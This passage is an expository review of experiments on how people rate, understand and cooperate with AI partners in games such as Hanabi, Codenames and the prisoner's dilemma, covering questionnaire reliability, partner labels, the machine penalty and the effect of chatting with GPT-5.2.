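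People found the rule-based program's aims about as clear as another student's. Both ratings were only slightly above 3.5, the middle of the scale. An AI that gets the same low rating as a human partner is not necessarily failing at something people usually manage in Hanabi.

The small gap between the human and the rule-based partner may partly reflect the fact that players had just learned which partner was which. That cannot easily explain the large gap between the two agents, because players knew both were AI. A difference in skill might explain it. The researchers expected Rainbow to be harder to interpret, but they also note that agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. Players may therefore have rated Rainbow low because it played badly, even if they understood its hints.

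### What a reliable scale measures

A questionnaire is reliable in the statistical sense if its items give consistent answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items ÷ variance of the total score)

If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than it would if they were unrelated, and alpha approaches 1. For the cooperativity scale, alpha was between 0.92 and 0.95 with the three Hanabi partners, which is excellent. But a high alpha does not mean that the players' impressions are correct.

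The cooperativity scale's high consistency also makes it hard to study one item on its own. Answers to the item about whether the partner made its aims clear correlated at 0.61 to 0.80 with the rest of the scale. The whole scale correlated at 0.67 to 0.84 with a separate measure of how competent the partner seemed. A player who thinks an agent is good may therefore agree that its aims were clear, that it was dependable and that it solved problems, without having considered its aims separately.

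*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* suggests that designers could use individual items to find out which qualities an agent lacks. The Hanabi results are of limited use for this because the learned agent scored between 2.1 and 2.9 on every item. The scores show that people disliked nearly everything about the agent, but not which change would help most.

The researchers dropped one of the original 15 items, which asked whether the agent "was able to realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal". Answers to it fitted poorly with answers to the other items, and players were less confident in them. Of all the items, it comes closest to asking whether the partner reasons about the player's thinking. Hanabi players see only hints, plays and discards, so they may have had little basis for an answer.

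In the teaming scale, the items about the player's own contribution were the least consistent, with an alpha of 0.37 to 0.50 in Hanabi. Players rated their own contribution between 4.5 and 4.7 whichever partner they had. With the learned agent, players who thought it less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). These ratings may be accurate, since the game gives players little chance not to cooperate. They may just as well come from players who think well of themselves and blame the partner for failures. Such players would be unlikely to report that they kept misreading the AI.

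Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people preferred these rule-based agents to these learned ones, but weaker evidence about learned agents in general. Both learned agents are years old and, unlike piKL3, neither was trained on records of human games.

### Ratings that change when the hints do not

A partner's style can affect ratings separately from its signals. This is easier to see in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help others pick out several words on the table. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024) studied people playing Codenames with a language-model assistant. They describe such games as hard for AI because players rely on social dynamics and sophisticated thinking.

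In a small study for a bachelor's thesis, van Schelven (2026) had people play an edited version of Codenames with three AI agents. Van Schelven prompted the agents to give similar hints but to comment on the game optimistically, pessimistically or like a neutral analyst. Participants consistently ranked the neutral agent as the most useful. If the hints were equally good, the commentary alone changed how useful people thought the agent was. But the hints may have differed too, because a prompt that changes a language model's tone may also change which words it chooses. Giving all three agents the same prewritten hints would rule this out.

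A Hanabi agent also has a style, even though it cannot comment. It can play quickly or slowly, take risks or avoid them, and give many hints or few. Players may like or dislike any of these habits whether or not they understand the hints.

### What to measure alongside ratings

Suppose a player correctly identifies the purpose of 80 per cent of partner A's hints and 50 per cent of partner B's, but A throws away three playable cards in every game and B never does. The player may well prefer B, trust it more and say that they understood it better. Researchers who collected only ratings would then recommend B, even though the player misread half of its hints.

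To find out how closely players' sense of understanding a partner matches their actual understanding, researchers would first need to test how players interpret its hints. After some of the hints, they could ask which card the partner wanted the player to act on, whether it wanted them to play, keep or discard it, and how sure they were. They would need to ask before the player sees how the card turns out. Researchers could check the answers against a rule-based agent's program or a learned agent's usual pattern of hints, then compare players' confidence with their accuracy.

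They would also need to know how good the partner's signals were. A player may identify few purposes because they reason poorly or because the partner's hints follow no pattern. One way to check is to count how often the cards an agent pointed to were playable, as in the game records for Full, Intentional and Outer. If two people play with the same agent and only one understands its hints, the agent's signals cannot fully explain the other's failure.

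Researchers need to measure the partner's other behaviour separately, mainly how many dominated moves it makes and how often it acts on the person's hints. They could then compare ratings of partners that make equally few mistakes but differ in how clear their hints are. If people still preferred the clearer partner, that would be much better evidence that they value being able to understand it.

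*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* recommends linking people's ratings on the cooperativity and teaming scales to their scores or errors, which the scales' creators have not yet done. It also recommends recording whether people follow or override an AI's suggestions and whether they say "we" when describing the game. Following a suggestion and saying "we" are useful signs of cooperation, but a player can do both while misunderstanding the partner.

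Players' dislike of an AI partner matters even when it doesn't come from misunderstanding. Siu and colleagues argue that experts are likely to be among the first to use AI partners in real work, so their opinion will affect whether anyone adopts them. Dislike can also impair understanding later, since a player who has given up on a partner has little reason to study its hints. Collecting ratings and testing interpretation after every game would help show which changes first. If ratings fall first, players may be losing interest in a partner they could have understood, but unclear hints are the more likely cause if interpretation is poor from the start and ratings fall afterwards.

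## Experiments that change what players are told about the partner

In the earlier Hanabi example, a hinted red card was 56 per cent likely to be playable if the partner chose its hints with a purpose, and 30 per cent likely if it did not. A partner label, which tells the player whether the partner is a human or an AI, can change which of these the player assumes, even when the partner's behaviour stays the same. People in some of the experiments described so far guessed which kind of partner they had, but in the following experiments researchers told them, sometimes falsely.

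When a partner could gain by defecting, the player has to judge both what the partner plans to do and whether it is willing to cooperate.

### Judging willingness as well as plan

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
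| Player defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Defecting pays more in a single round. But after each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average and the partner could respond to a defection. The next table shows the total points a player can expect from two plans against three kinds of partner.

| Partner's plan | Player cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects | Player always defects |
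|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 185 |
| Cooperate until the player defects, then always defect | 150 | 105 |
| Always defect | 68 | 85 |

The partners in the first two rows make identical moves as long as the player cooperates. Only the first is safe to exploit, but the player cannot tell from the partner's moves which one they have unless they defect.

Suppose the player has ruled out the first kind of partner and gives the second a probability of p. Cooperating is then the better plan if

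150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 17/62, or about 27 per cent. If the word "AI" lowers a person's estimate from 35 to 20 per cent, defecting becomes the sensible choice before the partner has made a move.

Telling players that their partner is an AI can also change how they play without changing what they expect the partner to do. A player who correctly expects an AI to cooperate may still defect, because they care about a human partner's earnings but not a program's.

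### A label in a game with a shared goal

In *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 164 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, play a cooperative word association game with partial information. People who believed their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative, felt more rapport with it, and described it in more positive words than people who believed it was an AI.

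The two groups did not differ in how often they won or how many turns they needed. If believing that the clues came from an AI had made people misread many more of them, their games should have gone worse, though whole-game results could hide a small difference.

A label alone can therefore shift questionnaire ratings like those in the Hanabi experiments.

### The cost of admitting to being a bot

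Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, varied both the partner people had and what they were told about it. They recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with a bot that used a learning algorithm called S++. Within each half, the researchers told some people truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

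People who played with the bot cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds, compared with 41 per cent for those who played with a person. The bot was especially effective at getting people to cooperate when they thought it was human, because it kept them cooperating while cooperation between people declined. Telling people their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage.

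The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, when people cooperated less with a supposed bot regardless of its earlier moves. They may have taken a human's cooperation as an offer and a bot's as a fixed routine that implied nothing about the next round. Or they may have read both as offers and felt less need to accept the bot's. Their choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

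Later rounds are harder to interpret because the bot's behaviour depended on how people treated it. S++ tracks its expected payoff and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation as that payoff falls. The expected payoff fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, so part of the ten-point difference may come from the bot's response to people's initial reluctance to cooperate.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people, truthfully, that they were playing with a bot, and added that people did better if they treated the bot like a human. This group behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

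### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) recorded both what people did and what they expected. Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, played a game once with either an anonymous human or an AI. In the first four experiments, the researchers told them the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and its choices did imitate those of earlier human players.

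| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. The 7-point difference in the prisoner's dilemma could still be real, since only about 100 people played with each kind of partner. But among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with an AI, so lower expectations of the AI cannot explain the whole gap in cooperation.

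In Trust, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first. The second player didn't need to predict what the partner would do, because the partner had already cooperated by passing on the decision. People in this role still took all 100 points far more often when the partner was an AI than when it was human.

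Participants might have thought the AI had passed the decision on for selfish reasons, because it stood to gain 40 points. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity, in which the partner could do the participant a favour that risked the partner's own payoff for no extra gain. The participant then chose between an equal split and keeping everything. After such a favour, 43 per cent chose the equal split with a human partner and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who kept everything reported significantly less guilt if the partner was an AI.

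Stag Hunt is the closest of these games to Hanabi or Overcooked, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns more by cooperating too. Telling players that the partner was a human or an AI made no significant difference overall in this game. Among people who expected cooperation, 98 per cent cooperated with a human and 91 per cent with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small drop to people being less sure of their prediction about the AI, so it looks more like uncertainty about the AI's intention than a wish to exploit it. The Stag Hunt result also counts against the idea that people mainly wanted to beat the AI, since defecting would have put them ahead of it but earned them less.

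People may see no harm in keeping all the money when their partner is a program that has no use for it. In follow-up experiments, the researchers told some participants that the AI's earnings went to an institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game. In Chicken, where a player gains by defecting only if the other cooperates, the effect was weaker than before.

In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this research and report a recurrent finding that people cooperate less with artificial partners, known as the machine penalty. They conclude that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate are separate parts of cooperation.

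### Talking to the partner before playing

The penalty did not appear when people could chat with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos ran their experiment with 234 people in two British university laboratories. Each person played seven games, and the instructions truthfully stated whether the partner was an AI chatbot or another participant. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

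| Partner and chat | People | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

With chat before every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.051). In the last three games, the difference fell to 3 points and could easily be chance. The larger gap in the last column also includes the partners' own choices, and GPT-5.2 cooperated more steadily than the human partners did.

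Unlike Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the researchers never mislabelled a human as an AI or an AI as a human, so the partner's behaviour changed along with the label. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 96 to 100 per cent of these games. People also had two minutes to chat with it but only 40 seconds with a human, and the two groups played in different cities. The experiment is good evidence that people can cooperate at a high rate with a partner they know to be an AI, but it cannot show that the word "AI" made them more cooperative.

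People's strategies also seemed to differ. The researchers estimated which of six simple strategies best explained each group's choices. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. It had an estimated share of 40 per cent in that group and zero among people playing with GPT-5.2. The most common strategy with GPT-5.2 was unconditional cooperation, at an estimated 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner.

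The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation is less certain (p = 0.062). Both changes are hard to estimate because the strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and in the games with GPT-5.2 and chat before every round, only 16 per cent of rounds followed a defection. A player who would have retaliated but whose partner never defected looks the same as one who would have cooperated regardless. The estimates also assign more than half the people in that group to strategies that react to defection, so they don't show that people generally trusted GPT-5.2 unconditionally.

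Without chat, people opened with cooperation in only 50 to 65 per cent of games, whereas GPT-5.2 almost always did. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6 per cent of cases. That resembles the exploitation in Karpus and colleagues' games, but there was no group of human pairs without chat, so we can't tell whether these people would have treated a human better. Some may also have misjudged the AI, which nearly always retaliated, often until the game ended. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three. People may have learned from experience what others learned from a chat, though pairs of people also tend to cooperate more with practice.

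### When nobody can see who gave what

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no sign of a machine penalty in groups. They analysed data from 236 participants recruited online. Each played ten rounds in a group of three people and one program. The researchers described the program as an AI in some groups and as a human in others. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round, and the players did not know which.

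Every round, each member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.625 tokens and the group gained 0.5. After each round, players saw the group's total contribution and their own earnings, but not what any other member had given.

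Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels. The researchers ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens, using a test they had not preregistered. People gave more when they or the others in their group had given more in the previous round. About 19 per cent had doubts about who was in their group, but leaving them out did not change the conclusion.

The players had little chance to read the AI's intention because they could not tell which contributions came from it. Whether the program gave everything or nothing made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for the group's earlier giving. People also could not exploit only the AI, because holding back tokens deprived two other people as well. A person who felt no duty to the program therefore still had a reason to give.

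In the survey, people in the AI groups were slightly less likely to say that they had aligned their behaviour with what the group expected of them (p = 0.031). This may reflect a weaker sense of duty that did not affect their behaviour. The survey asked several questions, and this was the only one of its kind to show a difference.

### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

Communication is the best-supported explanation for the high cooperation with GPT-5.2, since a single chat raised cooperation by 35 points and the AI was the same with and without chat. A chat might do this by revealing the partner's plan, by getting the person to make a promise, or by making the partner seem more like someone to whom a promise is owed. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier work in which prewritten messages from a program roughly doubled mutual cooperation. But according to Karpus and colleagues, that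 program succeeded only while people thought it was human, so the work does not establish that messages from a known AI have this effect.

Much of the benefit could come from the AI announcing a simple rule and then keeping it. In almost all of its statements about strategy, GPT-5.2 said it would return cooperation and punish defection. According to the earlier table, a person who believes such a statement can expect 150 points from cooperating and 105 from defecting, so they have a selfish reason to cooperate even if they feel no duty to. This also explains why chatting again before every round added less than a point, because once people knew the rule and saw the AI follow it, they had little left to discuss. Researchers could test this by comparing an AI that chats but never mentions its plan with a silent one whose rule appears on the screen.

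The same reasoning explains why people could treat AI partners worse in Karpus and colleagues' games. Those games ended after one play, so the AI could not retaliate, and players who correctly predicted that it would cooperate earned more by defecting. The S++ bot could retaliate, but people had to discover that through play.

Anonymous feedback may explain the result for groups, but the presence of other people may matter as much. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues that found a machine penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. Punishment removed the penalty only when combined with rewards. An experiment that showed each member's contribution while keeping the human majority would help separate the two explanations.

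Newer models are a weaker explanation. The program in the groups followed a fixed rule that researchers could have written decades ago, so its abilities cannot explain why the label had no effect. Anwar and Georgalos also cite three experiments from 2025 in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar drop when people knew that an AI was making decisions for someone else. When they were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally. People's general attitude to AI may have changed since 2019, but showing that would require repeating the same experiment with the same kind of partner.

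### Misreading the AI or feeling no duty to it

Clearer signals from a cooperative AI could help someone who defects because they wrongly expect it to defect. But they could encourage defection in someone who already expects the AI to cooperate and defects to take the points, because that person would be more certain of its cooperation.

To tell these people apart in a repeated game, researchers would have to ask them before each choice what the partner will do next if they cooperate now and what it will do if they defect. A person who thinks an AI cooperates unconditionally will give the same answer to both questions. If the AI would retaliate against a defection, this person has misread its plan, even though they have predicted every move so far correctly. Anwar and Georgalos did not measure beliefs but suggest doing so next.

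Testing for a sense of duty requires a different experiment, in which players don't need to predict what the partner will do. The second player's choice in the Trust game works because the partner has already moved and the game is about to end. Researchers could keep that choice the same and vary only who receives the AI's earnings, from nobody to a named person who would otherwise go without. If people shared more with the AI when a person stood to lose, they would be responding mainly to the harm to that person, not to their interpretation of the AI's move.

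In a game like Hanabi, it should matter less if players feel no duty to an AI partner, because a player who ignores the AI's hints also lowers their own score. Labeling the partner as a human or an AI could still change how people read the hints. To test this, researchers could show players the same recorded hints under each label and ask which card, if any, the partner wanted them to play.
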